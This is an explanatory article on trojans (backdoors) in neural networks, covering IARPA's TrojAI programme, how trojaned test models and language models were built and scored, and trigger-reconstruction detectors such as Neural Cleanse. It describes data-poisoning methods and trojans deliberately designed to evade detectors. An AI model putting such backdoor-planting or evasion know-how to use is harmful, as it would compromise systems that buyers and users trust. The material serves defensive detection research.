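# Detecting trojans in neural networks, and testing detectors on populations of models

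## What is a trojan in a neural network, and what must a detector decide?

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a collection of labelled examples. The trojan is stored in these weights. It is hard to notice because reading the weights reveals very little about what the network will do with a given input, and the network behaves normally on ordinary inputs. A trojan detector is a program that examines a trained network and judges whether it contains a trojan.

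In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted the first trojans in image classifiers and called for research into detecting them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, later set up a programme called TrojAI to do this. According to IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, the agency first briefed prospective contractors on 26 February 2019 and called for proposals that May. Work began in 2020. Four contractor teams wrote detectors, and four test partners, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to include removing trojans. In January 2026, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues reported on the whole programme in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

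### The stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from Gu and colleagues. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), by NIST's testers, uses a version of it to introduce their own work. Gu's team started from Faster R-CNN, a network that finds the signs in a street photograph and then classifies them. They had 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes, which were stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied training images that showed stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign in the copies, relabeled each copy "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. Adding doctored examples in this way is called data poisoning.

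The yellow square is the trigger. It affects inputs from the source class, stop signs, and makes the trojaned network output the target class, speed-limit signs. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, was 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without a trigger, that a network labels correctly. It averaged 89.3% for the trojaned network and 90.0% for a clean model, meaning one trained without a planted trojan. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

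An attacker needs both percentages to be high, and the paper puts this formally. Suppose the buyer will accept any model whose accuracy on a private set of test images reaches some level *a*\*. The attacker must deliver weights that

- reach accuracy *a*\* or better on the buyer's images, and
- give a different output from honestly trained weights on every input that carries the trigger.

The buyer's images do not contain the trigger, so the network's accuracy on them does not limit what it does when the trigger is present. More testing of the same kind does not help, because a larger set of ordinary photographs still contains no stop signs with yellow squares. The trojan has only a small effect on accuracy for clean images. In this case, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a careful buyer might have noticed if they had a trojan-free copy of the network for comparison.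 With handwritten digits, the same team planted a trojan for each of the 90 possible pairs of source and target digit, using a single bright pixel as the trigger, and the error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

To stay hidden in use, a trojan needs a trigger that is rare where the system operates. Otherwise, IARPA notes, the trojan will activate by accident and make users suspicious. The trigger can be an ordinary object. In IARPA's example, a classifier tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but a trojan makes it label anyone wearing a military patch a civilian.

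Triggers also differ in how many classes they affect. A universal trigger works on inputs of every class, while a class-conditional trigger works only on inputs of its source class. To build the class-conditional kind, the TrojAI testers also pasted the trigger onto training images of other classes and kept the correct labels, as Reese and colleagues describe. The network had to learn the combination of trigger and source class, because the trigger alone no longer predicted the wrong label. A detector that tests a class-conditional trigger only on inputs of other classes will miss the trojan.

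### What the buyer has to work with

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and what the defender has available. In the threat model TrojAI adopted, a buyer receives a model developed by an outside party and must decide whether to trust it. The buyer can run the model and read its weights, but has few or no ordinary inputs and no training data, and does not know whether the model has a trigger or what it would look like.

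*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists three ways a trojan can get into a model: the training data can come from a third party, the training can run on a third party's computers, or the model can be obtained already trained, with the trojan in it. Someone who has only the finished model faces the same problem in all three cases.

Inspecting the training data for poisoned examples will not catch every trojan. A person going through the training set could spot a picture of a stop sign labeled "speed limit", but the buyer of a finished model usually does not have the training set, and IARPA considers the vast public collections behind many models impractical to secure or monitor. Some attackers also leave the labels correct and hide the change in the image. Others do not touch the data at all. Wang and colleagues describe an attack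 on face-recognition systems in which the attacker searches for suitable weights in a trained network and alters them directly, which leaves no trace in the training data.

A trojan can still do damage after a buyer retrains the network on clean data. Gu's team took a trojaned US traffic sign network and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a buyer might when adapting a downloaded model. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate when the trigger was present. In a network adapted the same way from a clean US model, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

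For these reasons TrojAI concentrated on finished models and largely left out the search for poisoned data. It also excluded trojans built into a network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, on the ground that a buyer can fairly easily compare the delivered architecture with the published design. It therefore focused on behaviour hidden in the values of the weights.

Users of openly downloadable language models now face the same decision. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that scans a model's files without prior knowledge of the planted behaviour and returns a ranked list of suspected triggers. The tool cannot examine a proprietary model whose files the user does not have, and it works best on trojans that produce a fixed output.

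A buyer could skip detection and repair every model as if it had a trojan. Reese and colleagues object that repair always reduces accuracy on clean inputs, with no benefit if the model had no trojan, and that it may leave part of a trojan in place. However, any detector can miss a trojan.

### Trojans, ordinary errors and adversarial examples

Calling a model "trojaned" means partly that someone planted a behaviour in it on purpose. A detector has no access to the model's history and can examine only its weights and its behaviour. A model can misclassify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign even if nobody has attacked the model.

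A detector must distinguish a trojan from ordinary error. In *BadNets*, a clean traffic-sign network had an average accuracy of 90.0% on signs without stickers and 82.0% on signs with a yellow square, although nobody had trained it to respond to yellow squares. The same square reduced accuracy to 1.3% in a network with a trojan meant to produce random wrong labels. This difference is large, but it is one of degree, and weaker trojans would narrow it.

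Adversarial examples are harder to tell apart from trojans. An adversarial example is an input optimised after training to make an unmodified model fail. Gu and colleagues regard adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They cite contemporary work on the same subject, in which another group designed stickers that made an unmodified network misclassify stop signs. An attacker who plants a trojan chooses the pattern first and trains the model to respond to it, whereas someone attacking an unmodified model must use whatever pattern happens to work. An adversarial pattern can also be universal, causing errors on many different images, and is then very close to a universal trigger in its effect on the model's behaviour.

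Suppose a detector searches for a small patch that makes a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, and finds one. The patch may be an attacker's trigger, but it may also be an adversarial pattern that would work on a network without a trojan, or a sign that the network learned the boundary between two classes badly. Some models pick up trigger-like weaknesses, called natural trojans, from their training data with no attacker involved. Attackers can also use adversarial patterns as triggers, which makes the two harder to distinguish.

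Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major issue throughout the programme. Often the detectors had only picked up misclassification errors, and the contractor teams had to design filters to remove them. To help, the testers made the models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that a planted trojan would stand out more clearly. This makes the experiment cleaner, but probably also makes detection easier than it is for a buyer, since a purchased model may be mediocre and fragile without being trojaned.

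### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each model a score, say between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the model is more likely to be trojaned. The user picks a threshold and rejects every model that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of trojaned models that do.

Suppose a detector scores three trojaned models at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the trojaned models and one of the clean ones, so its detection rate is 67% and its false positive rate is 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 eliminates the false positive without changing the detection rate. At 0.35, the detector catches all three trojaned models but again flags one clean model.

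The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it can be computed by counting pairs. Three trojaned and three clean models form nine pairs. The trojaned models at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all three clean models, while the one at 0.4 outscores the clean models at 0.3 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.6. That gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 correctly ordered pairs out of 9, an AUC of 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

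TrojAI's first main metric was cross-entropy, which treats the score as a probability and penalises confident mistakes severely. If *p* is the score given to a clean model, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), which is about 2.3 for a score of 0.9, about 6.9 for 0.999, and infinite for a score of exactly 1. The early detectors were reasonably accurate, but their scores were poor estimates of probability. The teams spent much of their time adjusting the scores, and soon learned to clip extreme ones to avoid the largest penalties. The programme eventually switched to AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

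Dividing all six scores in the example by ten would leave the AUC at 0.89, but no model would then score near a threshold of 0.5. A buyer with a single model to judge needs a threshold and its false positive rate, which the AUC doesn't provide. How much that rate matters depends on how common trojans are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones, and a buyer screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are trojaned. The detector will flag 9 trojaned models and about 50 clean ones, so most of the alarms will be false. The same detector would look excellent on TrojAI's test sets, where roughly half of the models contained trojans.

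### Why testers build their own models

All of these measures require the tester to know which models are trojaned, and nobody knows this for a model downloaded from the internet. If the detector raises no alarm, the model may be clean or the detector may have missed a trojan, and the tester can't tell which. There is also no collection of trojaned models found in real use to practise on. Reese and colleagues tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, but they caution that this does not guarantee safety.

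Testers train their own models, some with trojans and some without, and record which is which. Such a set is called a model population. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) released software for producing trojaned models in bulk and used it to make a large set of trojaned digit classifiers. They then ran Neural Cleanse, an early and influential detector, on these classifiers, and it flagged about 18% of them. That is a poor detection rate, and it does not by itself show that the detector works, because a program that flagged 18% of all models at random would do equally well. Testers also need to run the detector on clean models to distinguish its results from random flagging.

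A trojan can leave traces inside a network that a detector could find. Gu's team found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their trojaned sign network, the last stage of image processing before classification, that were active only when the trigger was present. But they knew the trigger and could compare the network's activity with and without it. A detector has to work without knowing the trigger, and there are three main approaches. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a change to the input that would act as a trigger. Weight analysis assesses the model from its parameters, without running it. Classifiers trained on model behaviour label a model clean or trojaned based on its responses to a set of inputs, after training on other models that the defender knows to be clean or trojaned.

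## How is a population of test models built, and what is varied in it?

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's testers built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, in 27 datasets dated from June 2020 to December 2024. Each dataset served one round of the programme, and the testers aimed to make each round harder than the last. They first chose a task and suitable network architectures, then decided which features of the trojans to vary. They trained clean and trojaned models, rejected those that did not work well enough, and divided the rest into a public training set and hidden test sets.

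### The tasks and the images

TrojAI began with image classification, which researchers had often used to study adversarial examples. Image classification also suits trigger inversion, because a detector can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output and then adjust the image step by step. A detector cannot make such small changes to text, because text consists of separate words or pieces of words.

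According to NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, the programme moved on to text in 2021 and object detection in 2022. It added malware detectors at the end of 2022, agents trained by trial and error in 2023, and large language models in April 2024. The smallest networks had a few layers and the largest had 9 billion weights. The 194 large language models are 1% of the population but take up a quarter of its 3,259 gigabytes.

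For the early image rounds, the testers drew invented traffic signs and pasted them onto street photographs from driving datasets. They varied the viewing angle, the position of the sign, the rain and the fog. A trojaned model's training set also contained signs with a trigger pasted on. Because the testers made every picture themselves, they knew the exact size, colour and position of each trigger.

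### Choosing what to vary

NIST treated each round as a designed experiment. The testers set a few factors deliberately, to see how each one affected detection, and let others vary at random while keeping a record of them. In the first full round, described in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, they controlled three factors:

- the architecture, with three to choose from;
- the size of the trigger, about 6% or about 20% of the sign's area;
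- the share of the target class's training images that carried the trigger, about 10% or about 50%.

None of the three factors correlated strongly with the detectors' scores, and the testers controlled different ones in the next round. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, they varied the number of classes (around 10 or around 20), the form of the trigger (a polygon or a colour filter) and the number of source classes (one, two or all). They also began recording architecture as a factor, and the set included more than twenty kinds of network.

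These settings make 12 combinations. The public training set contained 552 trojaned models, or 46 per combination if NIST spread them evenly. With that many, a researcher can compare a detector's results on polygon and filter triggers with little risk that a difference arises only because the filter models had more classes.

The third round kept this design and added adversarial training, which makes small changes to some of the images so that the network gets them wrong, then trains it to label them correctly. The testers' notice, *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), cites false positives in the previous round's data as a reason for moving to a new round. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the changes had a strength of 4, 8 or 16 parts in 255 of the pixel range, and the procedure applied them to 10% or 30% of the training batches. In the fourth round, which TrojAI announced in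 *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020), one model could contain several triggers, and a trigger could depend on a condition.

The table below brings together the main factors across all the tasks. No single round varied all of them.

| Factor | Settings in TrojAI |
|---|---|
| Task | Image classification, object detection, text tasks, malware and network-traffic detection, navigation by agents, large language models |
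| Architecture | From small networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights |
| Trigger form | Polygon with 3 to 12 sides, colour filter over the whole image, word or phrase, pattern in an agent's surroundings, altered features of a file |
| Condition | None (a universal trigger), or a particular source class, location or colour |
| Effect | Misclassify an input; delete, add, move or misclassify a detection box; change an agent's goal; change a language model's answer |
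| Number of triggers | Up to four in one model |

### How the triggers differ

A polygon trigger covers a small part of the image, like the yellow square on the stop sign, while a colour filter changes every pixel, for example by giving the whole picture a sepia tone. Many detectors assume the trigger is a compact patch that has a large effect on the output, and a filter is not compact. The testers later added texture to the polygons to make them harder to reconstruct.

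For text, the testers inserted single words or short phrases as triggers. Readers are less likely to notice a common idiom than a string of random words, but ordinary users are more likely to activate the trojan accidentally by writing it. The programme did not try a text equivalent of the colour filter, such as a change of style across a whole passage.

The testers trained networks to have class-conditional triggers by including examples of other classes with the trigger and their correct labels. Triggers that depend on colour or location also need counterexamples. If a trigger should work only when it is red, or only at the bottom left of the sign, the training data must include correctly labelled examples with a blue trigger, or with one at the top right.

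Conditions also enlarge a detector's search. A network with 25 classes has 25 possible target classes for a universal trigger. For a trigger that works on one source class, there are 25 × 24 = 600 possible pairs of source and target.

Several triggers can share a source class if they look different enough. For example, a red polygon might change class 2 to class 3, while a blue one changes class 2 to class 4. Reese and colleagues say that four triggers per model was a practical limit, because adding more could cause ordinary misclassifications that detectors would wrongly flag as trojans.

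Trojans can have other effects in object detection. A detection network draws a box around each object it finds and labels the object, so a trojan can remove a box, add a false one, or misplace one. In one TrojAI example, a patch on a zebra makes the network miss that zebra but still find the others in the picture. Other triggers affected every object of a class, even when placed in the background of the image.

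Agents learn from rewards, so the testers changed the rewards instead of the labels. In a grid world called LavaWorld, an agent has to reach a green square without stepping into lava. Reaching the square at step *t*, out of at most *T* steps, earns a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, so faster routes earn larger rewards. Stepping into lava normally earns no reward, but the testers rewarded the agent for it when the trigger was present. The agent learned both behaviours.

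The first LavaWorld trigger changed the numbers describing the agent's surroundings before they reached the network. Few attackers could do this, since they would need access to the signal between the sensor and the network. A later version used a cross of five lava squares, which could occur in the world itself. In another environment, the trigger was other moving objects following or flanking a wheeled agent. Those triggers are closer to what a real-world attacker could arrange.

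The testers did not change any labels in the malware rounds. In the first of these rounds, the networks classified PDF documents using 135 numerical features, such as the number of pages. The testers selected between 3 and 30 of the most influential features, set them to chosen values in some harmless documents, and kept the label "harmless". A network trained on these documents can learn to associate those values with harmless files, and an attacker can then give malware the same values so that it is classified as harmless. The testers discarded any altered features that could not belong to a valid PDF.

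### Rejecting models that do not work

After each model was trained, the testers measured its accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate of its triggers. The models in the first three image rounds were all more than 99% accurate. High accuracy reduced false alarms from ordinary errors. The attack success rate mattered because a model whose trigger seldom worked would be labeled trojaned in the answer key even though it behaved almost the same as a clean one.

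The testers kept another 28,235 models outside the released datasets. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some missed the requirements for accuracy or attack success and others were surplus, so the total does not give a failure rate. More than half, 15,464, came from a single sentiment-classification round in March 2021. NIST has published the leftover models with a warning that they may be badly trained, but they could still be useful for testing how well a detector works on mediocre models.

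The models' labels can also be wrong. In the June 2020 round, a software bug left four training models and two test models without triggers, although they were labeled "poisoned". The test set had 100 models, 50 of them labeled "poisoned". A perfect detector would rank the 48 models with real trojans above all the clean ones, but would do no better than chance at ranking the other two above them, so its expected AUC would be (48 + 2 × 0.5)/50 = 0.98. The bug's effect on the scores was therefore small, but large enough to matter when comparing two very good detectors.

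### Training from scratch or starting from a public model

A tester can train every network from random weights, or take one working network and fine-tune it (train it further on new data). Both methods can plant a trojan, but they produce very different populations, and the difference affects which detectors do well.

Two networks trained from scratch can perform the same task equally well with quite different weights. A particular weight might be 0.31 in the first network and −0.74 in the second, and this difference would be almost no evidence of whether either contains a trojan. If both networks were instead fine-tuned from the same public model, a detector can subtract that model's weights from each network and examine only what fine-tuning changed. In an invented example, a weight of 0.500 in the public model might become 0.502 in the clean network and 0.530 in the trojaned one, so the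 detector would compare changes of 0.002 and 0.030.

Reese and colleagues say that starting from public models made detection significantly easier, especially for weight analysis, though trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. The testers trained from scratch whenever they could, to get a varied and difficult population. They started from public models in the object-detection rounds and in all the rounds with large language models, which would have cost too much to train from scratch.

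In NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, all the models started from Llama 2, a public language model with 7 billion weights. The testers fine-tuned half of them by changing all the weights, and half with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For the LoRA models, the published files contain the original model and the additions separately, so a detector can examine what fine-tuning added without subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.

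Reese and colleagues describe training from scratch as more realistic as well as more difficult. Whether it is more realistic for large language models is doubtful. In one of the attacks that concerned the programme, someone downloads a public model, adds a trojan by fine-tuning it, and uploads the result under a similar name. A buyer who recognises the original can compare the two models, as the detector does, but can't do so if the original is secret or unknown.

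### Three sets of models, and why the first one shrank

The testers divided each detection population into up to three sets. They released the training set with its labels, so that teams could use it to develop and train their detectors. They kept the test set on NIST's computers and used it for the official scores. Teams could submit a new version of a detector roughly every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune it to the test models by watching their scores, even without seeing the models. The third set, the holdout set, let NIST check for such tuning.

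Training sets became much smaller during the programme. The counts below are from Reese and colleagues, but NIST's page for the April 2024 round gives a different number of training models.

| Round | Task | Training models | Test models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 1,104 | 144 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of text | 1,656 | 504 |
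| April 2021 | Sentiment of text | 48 | 480 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 (2 on NIST's page) | 12 |
| October 2024 | Large language models | 11 | 136 |

The number of labelled examples fell from 1,656 in March 2021 to 48 in April. This is the clearest sign that the testers cut the number deliberately, since the task was the same and the test set stayed nearly as large. With 1,656 examples, a team could train a classifier to pick up whatever separated clean from trojaned models in that population, which was much harder with 48. The testers wanted more general detectors that would need only a few examples to adjust to a new kind of model. In some later rounds they provided just one clean and one trojaned model. This was also a more realistic test, because a buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled models of the same kind.

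According to NIST's page, the training set for April 2024 consisted of two models, both trojaned. The page refers teams to the public repository Hugging Face for clean models, but those would have been a poor substitute. The testers kept their fine-tuning data secret, so a clean model from Hugging Face could differ from a trojaned one in its training data as well as in having no trojan, and a detector might learn to recognize the difference in data instead of the trojan.

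The April 2024 round had only 12 test models, half of them with trojans. That gives 36 pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, so each pair a detector ranks in the wrong order lowers its AUC by almost 0.03. The August 2020 round had 72 models of each kind, or 5,184 pairs, so one wrong pair lowered the AUC by only about 0.0002. If the April 2024 testers used the two kinds of fine-tuning equally and split each evenly between trojaned and clean models, each combination had three models, too few to show whether one kind of fine-tuning made trojans easier to find.

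### How the sequestered test worked

The teams had to send their software to NIST, rather than receive the test models and return a list of verdicts. NIST chose this arrangement because the programme wanted detectors that worked automatically, and researchers who had the models might have inspected difficult ones by hand.

A team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and shared the file through Google Drive. NIST's system looked for new submissions about every ten minutes. It copied each one to an isolated virtual machine with a graphics processor and no network connection, ran it on the hidden models, and returned the scores and logs. A separate server first ran the detector on a few public models so that the team could check that it worked.

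For official results, the container also had to be able to retrain the detector on a new population of similar models, which let NIST use the detector after its developers had moved on. This took more engineering than research software usually gets, because the team could not step in if the program crashed.

The tests also limited time. The notice for the third round allowed 36 hours for 288 models, an average of seven and a half minutes each. For the language models in April 2024, NIST allowed 30 minutes each. A slow method could therefore fail the test even if it would eventually have found the trojan, though a buyer checking one important model might be willing to wait much longer.

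### From cross-entropy to AUC

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Suppose a detector examines *N* models, and let *q*ᵢ be the probability it gives to the correct answer for model *i*. If the model is trojaned, *q*ᵢ is the detector's score; if it is clean, *q*ᵢ is 1 minus the score. The cross-entropy is the average penalty

L = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *q*ᵢ,

and a lower value is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.693. To pass the first round, a detector needed less than 0.3465, half of that value, as TrojAI (2020) announced in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*. Giving the correct answer a probability of 0.71 every time would have been enough.

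Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so two detectors that reach the same verdicts can get very different results. For example, suppose a detector judges 95 out of 100 models correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 each time, and calls the other five, which are clean, trojaned. If it gives those five a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, its cross-entropy is 0.215 and it passes. If it gives them a probability of 0.999, its cross-entropy is 0.445 and it fails.

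The first round's holdout models gave a similar result. Perspecta passed with a cross-entropy of 0.281, while another team, trojaicy, exceeded the limit at 0.399. Their AUCs were much closer, at 0.920 and 0.895.

AUC, which later replaced cross-entropy as the main metric, also penalises a very high score for a clean model, but unlike cross-entropy it caps the penalty. With 50 clean models in the test, each one appears in one-fiftieth of the pairs of clean and trojaned models, so it can lower the AUC by at most 0.02, even if the detector is certain that it is trojaned.

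### Odysseus and the 2022 challenge

*Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) introduced Odysseus, a set of 3,460 image classifiers, about half of them clean. It includes more than 1,000 models trained on each of three standard collections of small images: handwritten digits, items of clothing, and everyday objects and animals. The models for each collection used four architectures, and the trojaned models used 47 trigger patterns as well as colour filters.

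In the early TrojAI rounds, a trigger sent its source classes to a single target class. In Odysseus, Edraki and colleagues also made trojans that sent each class to a different target, so that the same trigger might turn a 1 into a 2 and a 2 into a 3. The network then has to recognise both the object and the trigger to produce the intended wrong label. A detector that looks for one suspicious target class could miss such a trojan.

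Edraki and colleagues poisoned 15% to 20% of the training images. With less than 10%, the trojan often failed, and with around 50%, the model performed badly on clean images. They rejected a trojaned model if its accuracy on clean images differed from that of a clean model by about 2 percentage points or more. Because this rule compares trojaned models with clean ones directly, accuracy is of little use for telling them apart. A fixed minimum accuracy, such as 99%, has the same effect only if nearly all the models are close to the maximum.

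*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition held in 2022. Its detection task used 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, split into training, validation and test sets of 1,000 each. Each network was trained on one of four image collections, so contestants had 250 labelled networks per collection to train their detectors on. The triggers were small patches of random pixels or faint patterns blended into the whole image, and each trigger was universal, with a single target class.

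The organisers tried to make their trojans hard to detect. They fine-tuned clean networks to add the trojans and penalised changes that would make the result look different from a clean network. They also trained the networks to respond only to the exact trigger and not to similar patterns. In TrojAI, fine-tuning had made detection easier because the detector could compare many models with one public original. Here the organisers used fine-tuning to keep each trojaned network close to typical clean ones. So the effect of fine-tuning on detection depends on how the attacker does it and on what the defender has for comparison.

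Contestants in the 2022 challenge ran their detectors themselves and submitted only their predictions. *Tracks*, the organisers' rules, allowed five submissions a day for the validation set but only five in total for the test set. The rules also banned contestants from training extra networks, since this would have favoured teams with more computing power. Mazeika and colleagues relied on the contestants' honesty and checked the winners' code. This was much simpler to run than TrojAI's sequestered test, but it gave the organisers less control over how a team got its answers.

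In a separate part of the competition, contestants built the trojaned models. Each team received 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target class, and had to train a digit classifier to meet each one. The server rejected any set whose average attack success rate was below 97%, and measured how well standard detectors could separate the networks in each accepted set from clean ones. For the final round, the organisers used one of the best methods to build 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them trojaned. These trojans were designed by people trying to defeat detectors, whereas TrojAI's testers mostly chose triggers and conditions to cover a range of cases.

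The newer public populations contain mainly language models. NIST has catalogued the April 2024 and October 2024 test sets from its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* series, and last updated the October entry in September 2026. Anyone can now study these models directly, so a new result on them no longer counts as a sequestered test. Another public collection contains clean and trojaned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral models, and lists the attack, trigger and share of poisoned training data for each.

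## How can a detector reconstruct a hidden trigger?

Trigger inversion starts with a few clean inputs and a wrong answer, then uses optimisation to find a single change that makes the model give that answer for all of them. It guides the search with gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. Adversarial patterns can fool clean models too, so the detector must judge whether the change is smaller or easier to find than it would be in a clean model.

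### Searching for the smallest mask

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that many later image detectors build on. Its premise is that a trojan creates a shortcut. It takes a large change to make a clean traffic-sign network classify pictures of every other sign as "speed limit". If the network has a universal trigger for that label, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works cannot be larger than the trigger.

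Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern *p* gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask *m* gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pattern covers it. An image *x* then becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*,

calculated pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern has brightness 40 and the mask is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. A real sticker either covers a pixel or does not, but intermediate values let the search improve the mask in small steps.

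For each candidate target class *t*, the detector looks for the *m* and *p* that minimise

loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

over the clean images. Here *f*(*x*′) is the network's output for the changed image, and the loss is low when the network confidently answers *t*. The size of the mask, |*m*|, is the sum of its values, and λ sets the penalty for a larger mask. With too high a λ, the search would return a tiny mask that doesn't work, so Neural Cleanse adjusts λ as it goes to keep more than 99% of the changed images in class *t*. It repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes.

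Wang and colleagues tried this on six trojaned networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The target class stood out in all six, while no class stood out in the clean versions. The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they didn't always look like the originals. In four networks the trigger was a white square, and the reconstruction was in the same place but somewhat smaller. In the other two, the attackers had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons, and the reconstruction appeared in a different part of the image. In one of these two, its mask size was 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger.

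This mismatch does not affect the verdict, since any unusually small change is evidence of a trojan, but it does matter for repair. In one of those two networks, Wang and colleagues disabled 30% of the neurons in one layer, the ones that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network to answer correctly when the reconstructed trigger was present worked better, cutting the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.7%.

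### How small is suspiciously small?

To decide whether a mask is unusually small, Neural Cleanse finds the median mask size and measures how far each mask's size is from it. The median of these distances is called the median absolute deviation. A class's index is its mask's distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The detector flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

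Suppose a network has seven classes, with mask sizes of 20, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 80. The distances from it are 60, 20, 10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, and their median is 20. The smallest mask therefore has an index of 60/(1.4826 × 20) = 2.02. The detector barely flags this class, even though its mask is a third the size of the next smallest.

If the search had stopped at 21 instead of 20, the index would have been 1.99 and the network would have passed as clean. The verdict can also depend on classes unrelated to the trojan. Changing the 60 to 59 and the 100 to 101 raises the median absolute deviation to 21 and lowers the index to 1.93. The choice of clean images or the number of search steps can easily cause differences this small.

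The test can also flag a mask that is only slightly smaller than the others. If the sizes are 70, 78, 79, 80, 81, 82 and 83, the median absolute deviation is only 2, and the smallest mask has an index of 3.37. That mask is only an eighth smaller than the median, yet it looks more suspicious than the mask of 20 in the first example.

More classes mean more chances of a false alarm. In a trojaned face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 other classes. If the sizes of the reconstructed triggers followed a normal distribution, about 29 clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance. In the clean version of the network, no classes fell below it, so the normal distribution is at best a rough approximation.

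An outlier test also relies on most classes having no trigger. When Wang and colleagues gave more than 8 of the 43 classes in a traffic-sign network their own triggers, the test became unreliable. The search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, but small masks were too common to count as outliers.

### The cost of trying every class

Searching the 1,283-class network took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all of them, on one graphics processor. For the larger face-recognition networks, with 2,622 classes, a full search could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the classes settled after about ten steps, so they could finish the search for only the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for the 1,283-class network to 1.3 hours.

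Searching for class-conditional triggers requires checking every pair of classes, which would take about nine months on the same network at 14.6 seconds per pair. Wang and colleagues tested the pairwise search successfully on a digit classifier, which has only ten classes. They also suggested a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the computation, but left its evaluation to future work.

Reese and colleagues describe a faster method called K-Arm, from the TrojAI team at Purdue University. K-Arm works on one class at a time and repeatedly chooses which to optimise next, favouring classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It sometimes picks a less promising class at random, so a poor start does not rule out the true target. In one TrojAI model, the target's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation, so a detector that kept only the smallest masks from the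 first round would have missed it. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than detectors that searched every class.

### Triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. In tests on 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, it stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. Colour filters are harder to reconstruct. The mask formula can imitate some filters, since a mask of 0.3 everywhere with a brown pattern would tint a picture. But in a 224 × 224 pixel picture, that mask has a size of about 15,000, compared with 576 for a solid 24 × 24 pixel patch, so the penalty on mask size pushes the search away from the filter.

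Neuron-based search starts by looking for the trojan inside the network. One example is ABS (artificial brain stimulation), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019. ABS raises the activity of neurons and measures how this changes the prediction. If it finds neurons that switch the output from the source class to the target class, it searches for an input that activates them. The first step makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape, but it assumes that a few identifiable neurons control the trojan.

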